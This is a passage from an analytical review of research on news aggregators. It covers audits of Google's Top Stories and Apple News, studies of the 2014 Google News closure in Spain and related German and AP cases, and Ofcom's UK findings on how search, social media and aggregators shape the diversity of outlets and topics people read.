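Trielli and Diakopoulos had an outside baseline, the articles that the GDELT Project had collected for 178 of the same queries, but they used it only to test political lean. Neither audit compared each outlet's share of the published articles with its share of the box, which would be a test of concentration. If CNN wrote 5 per cent of the articles on a subject and took 20 per cent of the appearances, for example, volume would explain only part of its lead.

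Neither audit recorded which outlet published first, but recency clearly mattered. In 2017, 83.5 per cent of appearances went to articles that Google displayed as less than 24 hours old. Google could count that age from an article's latest update, so an outlet with enough staff to keep updating its articles could keep them looking new. Lurie and Mustafaraj suspect that continuous updates from major publishers crowded out other outlets during the Senate's hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the Supreme Court. Of the 241 outlets they counted in the five weeks after his confirmation, 118 had not appeared in the five weeks before. They assumed, without checking, that these 118 had been writing about Kavanaugh all along.

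Readers saw the same few outlets whatever the cause, but the cause matters for deciding what to change. If recency is responsible, Google could relax its preference for new articles, as Trielli and Diakopoulos suggest, without having to favour outlets for being small.

Their test of political lean is more informative. They classified outlets by whether liberal or conservative Facebook users were more likely to share them, so "left-leaning" describes an outlet's audience, not its articles. Left-leaning outlets took 62.4 per cent of appearances and right-leaning ones 11.3 per cent, while the rest had no rating. Much of this gap reflects which articles were available. GDELT had 2.2 articles from left-leaning outlets for every one from a right-leaning outlet, while the Top Stories box had 3.2. At GDELT's ratio, the box's 3,305 articles from left-leaning outlets would have appeared alongside about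 1,460 from right-leaning outlets, rather than the actual 1,028.

The difference is modest, and the baseline is shaky, because 84 per cent of the GDELT articles came from outlets without a rating, compared with 32 per cent in the Top Stories box. The subject of the search also affects which outlets have relevant articles. In the 2018 data, the Washington Examiner and Fox News, both on the right, were the top sources for "hillary clinton", while CNN and The Hill led for "michelle obama".

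### Apple's editors and its algorithm

*Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2020) compared two sections of Apple News in 2019, one filled by editors and the other by an algorithm. Apple reported that the app had more than 85 million monthly users. Editors picked five Top Stories at a time from the 100 to 200 that publishers pitched each day. The algorithm picked the Trending Stories, and the app showed four or six of them depending on screen size.

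The researchers first checked whether Trending Stories differed from person to person, because if it did, one phone's records might reveal little about what other people saw. To test for location, they ran two simulated iPhones, one at Apple's headquarters and one that appeared to travel through all 50 state capitals. The headlines always matched. To test for personal history, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $4 each to open the app exactly on the hour and send a screenshot.

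Of the 83 usable screenshots, 74 contained only headlines that a simulated phone with no history showed at the same time. The other nine each had one extra headline from the previous version of the list, probably because those phones were slow to update. This is good evidence that Apple did not personalise Trending Stories, although users who blocked an outlet stopped seeing it there. The test did not cover "For You", a separate section that Apple based on what each user read.

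The list was the same for everyone, so one simulated phone was enough for the main comparison, which ran from 9 March to 9 May 2019.

| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Number of outlets | 87 | 83 |
| Share of the largest outlet | 9.8% (Washington Post) | 16.1% (CNN) |
| Share of the three largest | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share of the ten largest | 55.7% | 74.8% |
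| Evenness | 0.780 | 0.689 |
| Effective number of outlets | 33 | 21 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |

Evenness is the Shannon entropy divided by its maximum for that number of outlets, so it is 1 when all outlets have equal shares. The effective numbers in the table are e raised to the entropy, which is evenness times the natural log of the number of outlets. For the editors, this is e^(0.780 × ln 87), or about 33. The two sections have almost the same number of outlets, but the editors' effective number is more than 50% higher than the algorithm's.

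The editors also chose stories from regional newspapers, such as the Miami Herald and the Baltimore Sun, when the subject warranted it. The algorithm selected no regional outlets, but it did select a one-person website about money management.

The evidence on soft news, meaning celebrities and entertainment, is weaker. Bandy and Diakopoulos looked for two- and three-word phrases that were much more common in one section's headlines than in the other's. In Trending Stories, "kate middleton" appeared 16 times (only half a per cent of 3,144 headlines), "justin bieber" 14 times and "florida man" 11 times. In Top Stories, "measles cases" appeared nine times and "affordable care act" seven times. The phrases show that the sections differed in subject matter, but the researchers did not classify the stories, so they give no percentage of soft news for either section.

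The comparison partly reflects different goals, since the editors looked for important stories and the algorithm selected popular ones. An algorithm with a different goal might have chosen more diversely, so the results don't establish that people choose more diversely than software. Editors can also rely on a few publishers. In an earlier study of the British edition of Apple News, which Bandy and Diakopoulos cite, six publishers supplied 75 per cent of the editors' Top Stories. Apple's editors featured only articles that publishers had supplied in Apple's own format, which takes some effort to produce.

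Greater outlet diversity did not guarantee greater political diversity either. Fox News supplied 15.9 per cent of Trending Stories, second only to CNN, but was not among the editors' ten most-used outlets, the tenth of which had a 3.7 per cent share. A conservative reader could therefore reasonably have found Trending Stories more balanced, even though its outlets were less diverse.

### What a better position is worth

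Outlets also compete for position, since readers look at some positions more than others. In Google's Top Stories box in 2018, 376 publishers appeared in first position at least once, 534 in second and 774 in third. Of those in third position, 307 never appeared in first or second. Lurie and Mustafaraj suggest that Google was deliberately "exploring", filling the first two positions with popular outlets and using the third to introduce readers to unfamiliar ones.

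This pattern could also arise without anybody intending to broaden readers' horizons, because any ranking that gives weight to an outlet's prominence will seldom put a little-known outlet first and will more often put it third. A publisher that reached third position once in ten weeks also counts the same as one that was there every day, so the counts don't show what share of the time little-known publishers held that position.

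Third position also seems to have brought the smallest increase in traffic. Trielli and Diakopoulos combined their 2017 records with traffic data from Chartbeat. In their model, an hour in the middle of the box was associated with about 15.5 per cent more visits to an article from Google, compared with about 9 per cent in first position, on the left, and 7 per cent in third, on the right. The model accounted for appearances in the ordinary search results, but Google may have given better positions to articles that were going to attract more readers anyway.

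An experiment can rule out that possibility by shuffling the articles. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) showed 370 Americans lists of ten articles on climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination. The articles in each list covered the same event but came from different outlets. Participants saw each article's headline and a label of left, centre or right, but not the outlet's name. They had to open one article per list. Because the order was random, each position would get 10 per cent of clicks if order made no difference. The top article got 17.8 per cent and the bottom one 7.8 per cent.

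In the researchers' model, each step up the list multiplies an article's chance of a click by the same factor. The observed gap, spread over nine steps, gives a factor of about 1.1, so an article gets roughly 10 per cent more clicks for each place it moves up. The effect was clear in the data as a whole but not statistically significant for climate change alone.

Displayed popularity had an even larger effect. In the second round of the experiment, 204 of the participants also saw like and share counts, which the researchers had assigned at random. Articles with the highest like count in their list got 21 per cent of clicks, and those with the lowest got 7.2 per cent. On a real service that displays popularity, a small early lead could therefore bring an article more clicks, regardless of its quality.

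The experiment probably understates the effect of order in some ways and overstates it in others. Participants had to click on something, whereas a reader of an aggregator can skim ten headlines and leave, and may never scroll far enough to see the tenth. But real readers can see the outlets' names, and some will look past the top article for one from an outlet they trust. The experiment's page also resembled a social media feed more than a news box. Still, the experiment shows that order alone changes what people open, so the outlets in the best positions gain readers partly because of their placement.

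### Google and Apple since 2024

Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, audited Google's news box before and just after the 2024 US presidential election. Their automated browsers searched for phrases such as "donald trump", "kamala harris" and "elections united states" from several states, once or twice a month from June to October and then on most days until 10 November. Ten outlets accounted for 51.5 per cent of news outlets' appearances in the monthly searches and 53.2 per cent in the daily ones. In Lurie and Mustafaraj's 2018 data, ten of the eleven largest publishers accounted for 44 per cent. Appearances may therefore have become more concentrated, but the later study used only about a dozen election queries, a much narrower sample than the earlier study's 48 queries on a range of political news.

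The Top Stories box, however, showed a wider range of outlets than the rest of the page. In Google's ordinary search results, the ten most frequent news outlets accounted for 88 per cent of news appearances in the monthly searches and 80 per cent in the daily ones.

Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten largest in the Top Stories box. Queries about Republican candidates roughly tripled the odds that an article came from a right-leaning outlet. On 3 November, left-leaning outlets had a share 13.5 percentage points higher for Democratic queries than for Republican ones, but the next day it was 17.8 points lower, so an audit of either day alone would have been wrong about the other.

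Makhortykh and colleagues had no baseline of published articles, so they could not tell how much of the lean came from Google. They suggest that Google's systems may have begun to treat some right-leaning outlets as less reliable after controversies over their coverage of the 2020 election. They also note that an outlet's lean does not show whether a particular article favoured a candidate.

The recent figures for Apple News come mainly from the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media. It records the top 20 stories each morning and looks up each outlet's bias rating from AllSides, a rating company. In January 2026 it found 440 stories from left-leaning outlets, 180 from centrist ones and none from the right, as MacDailyNews (2026) reported. The following month Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC, the US consumer protection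 agency, warned Apple that favouring articles for their politics could break the law if it went against the app's terms of service or consumers' reasonable expectations. In Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*, Apple replied that the app carries many publications, including Fox News and the New York Post, and that users can follow or block any of them, but this did not address the complaint about which stories readers see first.

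The letter seems to have had little effect on the counts. Eight articles from right-leaning outlets, 2 per cent, reached the morning list in the rest of February, according to *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026), published by NewsBusters, the group's own website. In *60 to 1*, Moon (2026) counted 6,849 Apple News stories from rated outlets over a full year. About 1 per cent came from the right and 71 per cent from the left. On Google News, about 4 per cent of 6,317 stories came from the right.

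The group has an obvious interest in the result, but its method is simple enough for others to repeat, and AllSides did a similar count. AllSides reviewers looked at sections that were the same for all users, over two-week periods. According to mikethunderphillips's Substack post *the algorithm is not neutral*, they found that 50 per cent of Apple News articles came from the left and 2 per cent from the right, compared with 73 and 1 per cent for Google News. The samples were small, between 140 and 315 articles per service, according to the Dallas Express.

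The right's share of Apple News is tiny in both counts, but the left's share depends heavily on who is counting and when. It also depends on how AllSides rates a few prolific outlets. The Media Research Center classes the Associated Press as "leftist" (Fortune, 2026), and the agency supplied 54 of January's stories. Rating it as centrist would lower the left's share that month from 71 to 62 per cent and leave the right's at zero.

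In January, the Washington Post supplied 72 of the 620 stories, or 11.6 per cent, and together with the Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal it supplied 29 per cent. The three largest outlets therefore had at least that share, compared with 23.7 per cent of the editors' choices in 2019. Apple's top stories may have become more concentrated, but the comparison is rough because the January sample was a list of 20 stories taken once each morning, while the 2019 sample came from watching five positions for two months.

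None of these counts shows what a neutral selection would have looked like. NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026) offers one baseline by comparing the outlets that aggregators promote most with the 50 most-visited US news sites. Readership is a reasonable standard for a service that aims to reflect what people want, but it would leave out a small newspaper with an exclusive story.

The baseline matters just as much when a complaint is about a single subject. The Media Research Center reported that neither Apple News nor Google News put a negative headline about Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in Michigan's Democratic primary, in its morning top 20 between November 2025 and 21 July 2026. The group found at least 117 critical stories elsewhere, all but 13 from right-leaning outlets. Google disputes the report, according to Straight Arrow's *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical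 news stories*. A list of 20 national stories leaves out almost everything published that day, so the absence of critical stories would mean much more if favourable ones had regularly made the list.

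## What happened when Google News closed in Spain

In December 2014 Google closed Google News in Spain but kept it open in neighbouring countries. Economists used the closure to estimate how much an aggregator increases or reduces news reading. Audits of what Google and Apple showed people can't measure this effect, because they don't record what the same people would have read without an aggregator.

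### Market expansion and substitution

Publishers complained that Google News took their readers, and Google replied that it sent them new ones. Both can be true at once. Economists speak of market expansion when an aggregator leads people to outlets they would not otherwise have visited. Substitution happens when people read the headlines and excerpts on the aggregator and skip a visit they would otherwise have made. For any one outlet,

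net change in visits = visits gained by expansion − visits lost to substitution

Suppose a regional newspaper would get 1,000 visits a day without aggregators. An aggregator brings it 150 visits from people who had never heard of it (expansion), but 60 of its usual visits disappear because those readers find the headlines enough (substitution), leaving it with 1,090. If the aggregator closes, the newspaper loses 90 visits, or 8.3 per cent. A researcher who sees only this net loss can conclude that expansion was larger than substitution, but cannot tell whether substitution removed 60 visits or none.

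The sum also doesn't capture changes in how people visit. Someone who used to open the newspaper's front page and pick an article may now go straight from the aggregator to the article. The number of visits stays the same, but the newspaper loses a view of its front page and the advertising there.

### Spain's compulsory fee

From January 2015, Spain's reformed intellectual property law required services that posted links with excerpts of news articles to pay the publishers. Calzada and Gil (2016), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, trace the fee to lobbying by AEDE, an association of newspaper publishers. Unusually, publishers could not waive it. If the fee had been voluntary, some of them could have made their own deals with Google, putting their rivals at a disadvantage. Other publishers opposed the law, and Spain's competition regulator asked for changes to it.

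On 11 December 2014, Google announced that it would close the Spanish edition of Google News five days later. Google News carried no advertising, so Google would have been paying for a service that earned nothing directly.

### What Google News users stopped reading

In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) followed individual desktop users in Spain through the closure. The users browsed with Microsoft products and had agreed to share their data for research. About 158,000 of them were active enough to study.

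To estimate what Google News users would have read without Google News, Athey and colleagues paired each user with a similar person who had not used it, forming what they call a synthetic control group. They matched people on what they read after the closure, from 7 January to 17 March 2015, when both had the same tools for finding news. Researchers usually match people on their behaviour before an event, but before the closure only one member of each pair used Google News, so two people who read the same amount then probably differed in how much they cared about news. The matching produced 2,317 pairs, in which the typical Google News user opened 292 news pages after the closure and the typical match 293. The researchers then compared what the two groups had read in the weeks before the closure.

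In those weeks, for every 100 news pages that a match opened, a Google News user had opened about 110 on publishers' sites and another 12 on the Google News homepage. The researchers count homepage views as news consumption, so by their measure the Google News users had consumed about 20 per cent more news than their matches. When the service closed, the users lost all 22 or so extra page views, about 10 of which had been on publishers' sites.

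Both percentages are really log differences, of 0.197 and 0.096. A log difference of 0.197 means that people consumed 22 per cent more news with Google News, or equivalently that they consumed 18 per cent less once it had gone. Converting the study's other results to ordinary percentages gives the following comparison for the weeks when Google News was open:

| Pages opened by Google News users, compared with their matches | All pages | Articles | Landing pages |
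|---|---|---|---|
| All publishers | +10% | +33% | −8% |
| 20 largest publishers | +2% (not significant) | +22% | −13% |
| Smaller publishers | +30% | +56% | +5% (not significant) |

Landing pages are outlets' front pages and section pages. That column shows clear substitution. Readers who could go straight to an article viewed fewer of the large outlets' front pages. For the 20 largest publishers, extra article views roughly offset this loss in total page views, though perhaps not in revenue, since landing pages bring in a large share of advertising money. That helps explain why big newspapers campaigned for a fee on a service that wasn't reducing their total page views. Smaller publishers gained article views without losing landing-page views.

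Google News also increased the time readers spent on publishers' pages, by 38 per cent for smaller publishers and by 11 per cent even for the largest. Readers who clicked through were therefore doing more than glancing at the articles.

The closure also changed which news people read. Athey and colleagues sorted articles into about 300 subjects by comparing them with Spanish Wikipedia entries. They called a subject scarce for a reader if that reader's usual outlets covered it less than the average outlet did. For example, if sport makes up 5 per cent of the articles in the newspapers someone reads and 20 per cent across all newspapers, sport is scarce for that person. Google News supplied 44 per cent of its users' reading on scarce subjects and 32 per cent of their reading on other subjects.

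After the closure, reading of breaking news on little-covered subjects fell by almost 70 per cent, while reading of older news on well-covered subjects fell by less than 20 per cent. In the researchers' model, a story's scarce coverage accounted for a drop of about 30 per cent, its being breaking news for 22 per cent, and its being hard news (anything except sport and celebrities) for 14 per cent. These losses make sense because readers won't learn about a hospital strike from a business newspaper's front page, and they can't look for an article they don't know exists.

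The evidence suggests that readers saw a more diverse mix of outlets through Google News than when they went to articles directly. The researchers calculated a Herfindahl index for each reader and subject by squaring each outlet's share of the reader's attention and adding the results. The index is 1 for a reader who uses one outlet and 0.5 for a reader who divides attention equally between two. On Catalan independence, it averaged 0.53 for articles reached through Google News and 0.80 for articles reached directly. The pattern was the same for the other subjects listed.

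Google News sent people to more outlets but concentrated their clicks on fewer subjects. The five most popular subjects accounted for 39 per cent of the page views that came through Google News, compared with 29 per cent of those from direct visits to outlets. This doesn't prove that Google News narrowed the range of news anyone read overall, since a person could use it for politics and a favourite newspaper for everything else.

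The study did not measure viewpoint diversity. Athey and colleagues point out that the smaller outlets might have done their own reporting or mostly copied larger outlets. If they mostly copied, Google News sent readers to more outlets without giving them more accounts of an event, and took some of the reward from whoever did the reporting.

### The closure in outlets' traffic figures

Calzada and Gil studied how the closure affected news outlets, using estimates of daily visits from the web measurement company SimilarWeb. Their final study compared 50 Spanish outlets with outlets in France and Italy, where Google News stayed open, according to VoxEU's *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe*. Daily visits to the Spanish outlets fell by 8 to 14 per cent relative to the foreign ones, and the fall grew over the first six weeks.

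Sports and regional outlets lost the most traffic. National outlets lost little, and business outlets had no measurable loss. Losses were also larger at outlets with a low national rank and at those with few foreign visitors. Advertising revenue fell too, more on the content pages that Google News had linked to than on front pages.

Foreign outlets are an imperfect guide to what would have happened in Spain without the closure. In the fourth week after it, terrorists attacked the Paris offices of the magazine Charlie Hebdo, and visits to French news sites soared, which made Spanish outlets look worse by comparison. In their 2016 draft, which had no Italian outlets, Calzada and Gil first estimated a long-term fall of about 20 per cent. When they allowed for a different trend among French outlets, the estimate dropped to 11 per cent.

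The draft also reports that readers did not substitute direct visits to Spanish outlets for Google News, since these visits fell by 14 per cent after the closure. Athey and colleagues did find such substitution among Google News users, who had gone directly to outlets less while the service was open. Their evidence is better on this point because they could see which page each person came from, whereas Calzada and Gil had only monthly figures for the share of visits from each source. Calzada and Gil estimated direct visits by multiplying daily visits by these shares, which hardly changed, so the estimate was almost bound to fall along with the total.

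### How much the Spanish estimates can bear

Athey and colleagues take the similar result from SimilarWeb's data as a sign that their Microsoft users were broadly typical, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two figures cover different groups. Their 10 per cent applies to people who used Google News, while the 8 to 14 per cent applies to everyone who visited a Spanish outlet. If Google News users did a quarter of the country's news reading, a 9 per cent fall in their page views would lower the total by only about 2 per cent.

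Weighting may explain part of the gap. Calzada and Gil's estimate is an average across outlets, so a regional newspaper that lost a fifth of its visits counts as much as El País. Visits and page views can also change by different amounts, because a person who arrives from an aggregator may read one article and leave. The two studies agree more convincingly on which outlets lost traffic than on the total loss across Spain.

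The people in these studies also differ from news readers in general. Microsoft users accounted for less than half of news browsing on PCs, and neither study covered phones. Anyone who had opened Google News even once before the closure counted as a user. When Athey and colleagues required at least five sessions, the gap in page views on publishers' sites rose from 10 to 12 per cent, and the gap in articles also widened. One would expect this if Google News was the cause.

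Other aggregators closed too. Athey and colleagues write that Yahoo and Bing News followed Google News, and Calzada and Gil name five small Spanish services that also closed. In the comparison between countries, any effect of these other closures counts as an effect of losing Google News. This is less of a problem in the comparison between individuals, because people in the control group could also lose Yahoo or Bing, and their reading stayed about the same through the closure. Users do not seem to have moved in large numbers to the remaining aggregators, since traffic to two of them, Menéame and Kiosko, did not change noticeably.

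Both studies cover only months. Readers might later have found other ways to discover small outlets, or gradually forgotten those they had found through Google News. The growing losses in SimilarWeb's data fit gradual forgetting, but Athey and colleagues saw a sharp drop at the closure that then held steady. Their method also assumes that Google News left no lasting habits. If it had made its users permanently more interested in news, the researchers would have matched them with people who were already that interested without it, and would have underestimated what the service added. Starting the matching period two weeks later gave almost the same results, so any such habits did not fade quickly enough to be detected.

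### Publishers who opted out in Germany

Germany had passed a similar law in 2013, but that law let publishers waive the fee and let aggregators use short excerpts for free. In October 2014 Google told German publishers that it would show full excerpts and images only for those that waived payment. Members of VG Media, a group that collected fees for more than 200 publishers, refused. From 23 October, Google News still linked to their articles but with less text and no images.

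The refusal lasted two weeks. Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, said that the downgraded listings had reduced traffic by nearly 40 per cent and that traffic from Google News had fallen by almost 80 per cent. On 5 November Axel Springer and others gave Google a free licence. Spanish publishers could not do the same because Spain's fee was compulsory, and Google closed the whole service there instead.

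The published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* estimates that Axel Springer's outlets lost 8 per cent of their visits, and finds no significant effect across all the outlets that opted out. The 8 per cent is compatible with Döpfner's figures if those refer only to visits from Google. It also measures something different from the Spanish estimate, because Axel Springer's links stayed on the page next to rivals' links, which had longer excerpts and pictures, and some readers probably clicked on a competitor instead. A publisher can lose visits this way even if the aggregator doesn't increase news reading overall.

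The main evidence against the idea that aggregators help small publishers also concerns competition between outlets on the same page. *Competing for attention on digital platforms* (Meyer, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 local news outlets in Germany. In August 2014 the web portals GMX, Web.de and T-Online stopped showing content from VG Media's members, which included 57 of these outlets, but kept showing the other 83. The study used audited visit counts, which are more reliable than estimates from a panel of users.

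After Google News closed, a local outlet bigger than three-quarters of the sample lost about 4 per cent of its visits, while one bigger than only a quarter gained about 17 per cent. Outlets covering a broad range of subjects lost 12 per cent, and specialised ones gained 10 per cent. Meyer and colleagues argue that readers can't judge an article before reading it, so they choose names they know. On an aggregator, a small outlet's readers come across better-known competitors and some of them switch, but few people switch the other way.

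The gain is well measured, but the reason for it is less certain. The researchers assume in their model that once an outlet leaves an aggregator, its readers no longer see the alternatives. This is hard to accept because the portals stayed open and kept showing the competitors, so a small outlet's readers could still have found them there.

The German result contradicts the Spanish one less than it seems to. In Spain every outlet lost Google News at once, and readers lost a way of discovering news. In Germany readers could still discover news in most of the same ways, and the removal mainly changed how outlets shared the audience. The two studies also use "small" differently. Athey and colleagues count any publisher outside Spain's top 20 as small, while Meyer and colleagues' small outlet had roughly 125,000 visits a month. An aggregator could increase the total audience for lesser-known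 outlets and still send most of that audience to the better-known ones among them.

### When Associated Press articles disappeared from Google News

A dispute in the United States let researchers test what happens when an aggregator loses one large source. Google hosted Associated Press reports on its own pages, but around 23 December 2009, as their contract neared its end, it stopped adding new ones for about seven weeks. Yahoo! News carried them throughout. In *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) compared which sites users of the two services visited next.

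Monthly visits to Google News rose from 78.2 million in December to 79.4 million in January despite the removal of so much material, which suggests that people did not come mainly to skim. But compared with Yahoo! News users, the odds that a Google News user went on to a news site rather than some other kind of site fell by 28 per cent. If those odds had been even, the share going on to a news site would have dropped from 50 to 42 per cent. Sites with mostly local news and sites with mostly national news lost more than others.

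The estimate is uncertain and statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. But there was no similar change over the same months a year earlier, and once Google had fully restored the agency's articles in October 2010, the odds were nearly double their January level. Some of that increase may be because the restored articles appeared more prominently.

These results are surprising because Google News showed long Associated Press texts, not just excerpts, so readers could have stopped there. Instead, having the agency's reports on the site seems to have made people more likely to look for further coverage. Chiou and Tucker give the example of a report on Michigan's depressed economy, which appeared with links to related coverage in newspapers such as the Detroit News.

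### After the return, and with summaries instead of links

In 2021, Spain adopted the European Union's newer copyright rules, which let outlets negotiate directly with Google (Foo, 2022). That November, Clemares (2021) announced the service's return in *Google News to return to Spain*, and it reopened on 22 June 2022. Google said its absence had hurt Spanish publishers, and Owen (2022) cited the 20 and 10 per cent estimates in support.

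If those estimates still held, the reopening should have brought extra visits mainly to smaller outlets. But they describe desktop readers in 2014, and after almost eight years away, Google News had to win over people who had formed other habits. A rise in visits after June 2022 could also be partly due to the new agreements between Google and publishers rather than the reopening itself.

Applying the results to products that summarise the news is riskier still. Google News in Spain showed a headline and a few sentences, so readers had to click for the rest. The regional newspaper in the earlier example gained 150 visits from the aggregator and lost 60. If a summary answered most readers' questions, the gain might shrink to 50 and the loss grow to 120. The newspaper would then have 70 fewer visits than without the aggregator, although just as many people would have seen its reporting in some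 form.

However, more text on an aggregator's page does not always mean fewer visits to publishers. Axel Springer lost visits when Google showed less of its articles, and the long Associated Press reports seem to have led readers to other coverage. But both cases depended on links that competed for attention or offered something further to read. A text that combines the agency's report with the Detroit News's local detail gives readers less reason to open either article. Meyer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which readers sometimes skipped the full article even when the excerpt was short. Direct evidence on combined texts has to come from studies of products that write answers, such as an experiment that removed Google's AI Overviews from some people's search results.

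## What people in the UK read through search, social media and aggregators

Most adults in the UK get some of their news through online intermediaries, Ofcom's term for services that pass on other organisations' news. In Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026), 73 per cent said they had used one for news in the past month, while 57 per cent had gone directly to a publisher's website or app. Social media and video-sharing platforms reached 60 per cent of adults, AI tools 21 per cent and news aggregators 17 per cent. Search engines also count as intermediaries, but the nearest figure for them is from 2025, when Ofcom found that 34 per cent of adults got news through Google's services, which include more than search.

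People also spend more time with news on intermediaries than on publishers' sites. Ofcom estimates that adults spend 72 minutes a day on news, including 26 on intermediaries and only eight on publishers' websites (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). But intermediaries mostly supplement other sources of news, such as television, and only 5 per cent of adults rely on intermediaries alone.

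Estimates of AI use vary widely. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that 4 per cent of UK respondents used AI chatbots for news, the lowest share in any of the 48 markets surveyed. The average across those markets was 10 per cent, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The Reuters Institute asked about weekly use of standalone chatbots, whereas Ofcom asked about the past month and had recently broadened its definition of news to include what people come across by chance. Ofcom would count someone who asked ChatGPT about an election result three weeks ago, but the Reuters Institute would not. Differences in the list of products can't explain the whole gap, because 13 per cent of Ofcom's respondents had used ChatGPT.

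### How Ofcom sorted people's reading into topics

Ofcom also studied which articles people open, using browsing records that the research company Ipsos collected from a panel of UK adults. Ofcom's *Online intermediaries and the diversity of news content* (2024) covers 8,592 people from 15 September to 15 October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The 2025 paper uses the same records and adds an analysis of public service broadcasters.

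The researchers kept only visits to 23 news outlets, where the panel had opened 57,648 different articles. They identified each article's topic from its headline, partly because paywalls cut some texts short. A language model turned each headline into an embedding of 384 numbers, and another program compressed these to five while keeping similar headlines close together. A clustering algorithm then grouped the headlines into 106 topics of at least 50 headlines each, leaving out those that fitted no group. The largest topic was the reality show Married at First Sight, with 2,606 articles, followed by that autumn's fuel and energy crisis, with 1,874.

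Some topics are much broader than others. One covers a single crime, the murder of Sarah Everard by a police officer, while another covers reviews of books, films and television programmes. Someone who read ten reviews of ten different works could score the same as someone who read ten articles about the murder. The method also makes some of the same mistakes as aggregators' software. In early tests it often put boxing matches and court battles in the same topic.

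Next, the researchers worked out how people had reached the articles. They counted a visit as direct if the person had opened an outlet's homepage within the previous five steps, unless the person had used a search engine, social network or aggregator more recently, in which case they attributed the visit to that source. Direct visits made up 43.3 per cent of the total, search 6.7 per cent, social media 5.5 per cent and aggregators 0.5 per cent. The remaining 44 per cent came from elsewhere, such as links in emails.

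Finally, the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of each person's reading, once for topics and once for outlets. They included all the articles a person had opened, however they had reached them. They left out people who had opened fewer than ten articles, which removed more than half of the panel.

### Many outlets, few topics

To make the results easier to read, Ofcom rescaled entropy so that the least varied reader in the sample scores 0 and the most varied scores 1. Its model then predicts the following scores for people who get all their online news in one way:

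| Route to the news | Outlet diversity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets' homepages | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Social media | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Aggregators | 0.79 | 0.56 (not significantly different from homepages) |
| Search engines | 0.80 | 0.19 |

These scores don't translate directly into numbers of topics, but an invented example shows their scale. If the most varied reader had an effective number of 32 topics and the least varied had 1, a score of 0.66 would mean about ten topics, 0.56 about seven, 0.46 about five and 0.19 about two.

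Ofcom's explanation is that a homepage belongs to one outlet but shows headlines on many subjects, like the front page of a printed newspaper. A social media platform may instead identify what a user likes and find more of it from many outlets. A football fan might read about the same transfer in five newspapers, seeing a range of outlets but only one topic.

Search engines are different because users choose the subject, so the low topic score for search probably owes more to what people type than to personalisation. Someone who searches for "petrol shortage" will get articles about petrol however neutral the software is. An earlier experiment that Ofcom cites supports this reading. Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018) created artificial Google accounts with different interests and found that the same news search returned nearly identical articles for all of them, although the accounts' personalised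 Google News feeds did follow their interests.

Recommendation software doesn't have to narrow the range of topics, either. When Möller and colleagues (2020) simulated recommendations for a Dutch newspaper, the algorithms offered more diverse topics than the human editors did.

Ofcom's data also give opposite results depending on whether everyone's reading is pooled. When it is, the most popular topic accounted for about 18 per cent of direct visits but only about 12 per cent of those from social media, so social media looks more diverse. But each person's own favourite topic accounted for close to 30 per cent of direct visits and 45 per cent of those from social media. Favourite topics varied widely among social media users, but each user concentrated more on their own.

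Part of the gap in topic diversity could reflect how much people read, since someone who opens ten articles can't cover more than ten topics. Ofcom's model includes only the shares of each route, not the amount people read, so if those who rely on search read less, they will score lower even if their interests are equally broad.

Ofcom also measured variety as the average pairwise distance between the embeddings of all the headlines a person had opened. This distance should not shrink just because someone reads little, and calculating it does not require sorting headlines into topics, the step to which the results were most sensitive. By this measure, too, people who relied on search or social media had less varied reading than those who used homepages. The predicted distance was 1.02 for search and 1.29 for homepages. Light reading is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

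### Aggregators on their own

There is much less evidence on aggregators than on search and social media, because only about one visit in 200 came from an aggregator. Aggregators scored 0.10 lower than homepages for topic diversity, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 lower to 0.03 higher. They might therefore narrow the range of topics people see about as much as social media seems to, or not at all. Ofcom suggests that aggregators are more like homepages than social media is, because they tend to combine recommendation software with choices by editors.

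The distance measure is less favourable to aggregators. They scored 0.18 below homepages, a statistically significant difference and slightly larger than the 0.15 gap for social media. Ofcom mentions only social media and search when discussing this check, but the aggregator result is a reason not to be reassured by the lack of significance in the main analysis.

More than half of the visits that came through aggregators were on the person's favourite topic, but this figure probably exaggerates how narrowly these people read. Ofcom worked out each person's favourite topic separately for each route, and many people probably had only one or two visits from an aggregator. Someone with one visit necessarily has 100 per cent of their visits on their favourite topic, and someone with two has at least 50 per cent.

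The result for outlets is more certain, because even at the low end of its confidence interval, the model predicts an outlet diversity of 0.64 for someone who relies entirely on aggregators, far above the 0.11 for homepages. This fits the finding from Spain that readers used more outlets through Google News than directly.

Ofcom's records leave out reading inside apps, so if someone spent half an hour reading full articles in Apple News, the records would include none of those articles. The results describe people who left an aggregator to read in a browser and may not hold for people who stay inside the aggregator.

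### Readers of the BBC and other public broadcasters

In the 2025 paper, Ofcom compared people by how much of their online news came from the BBC, ITV and Channel 4, which are public service broadcasters. The law requires these broadcasters to provide high-quality television news on national and international matters, but for ITV and Channel 4 this duty does not cover their websites. Most people in the sample got either very little or nearly all of their online news from these broadcasters. The model predicts a topic diversity of 0.50 for people who got none of their online news from them and 0.61 for those who got all of it from them.

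This difference is real but small. The share of people's news that came from public broadcasters accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation between people in topic diversity, whereas how they reached their news accounted for 18 per cent.

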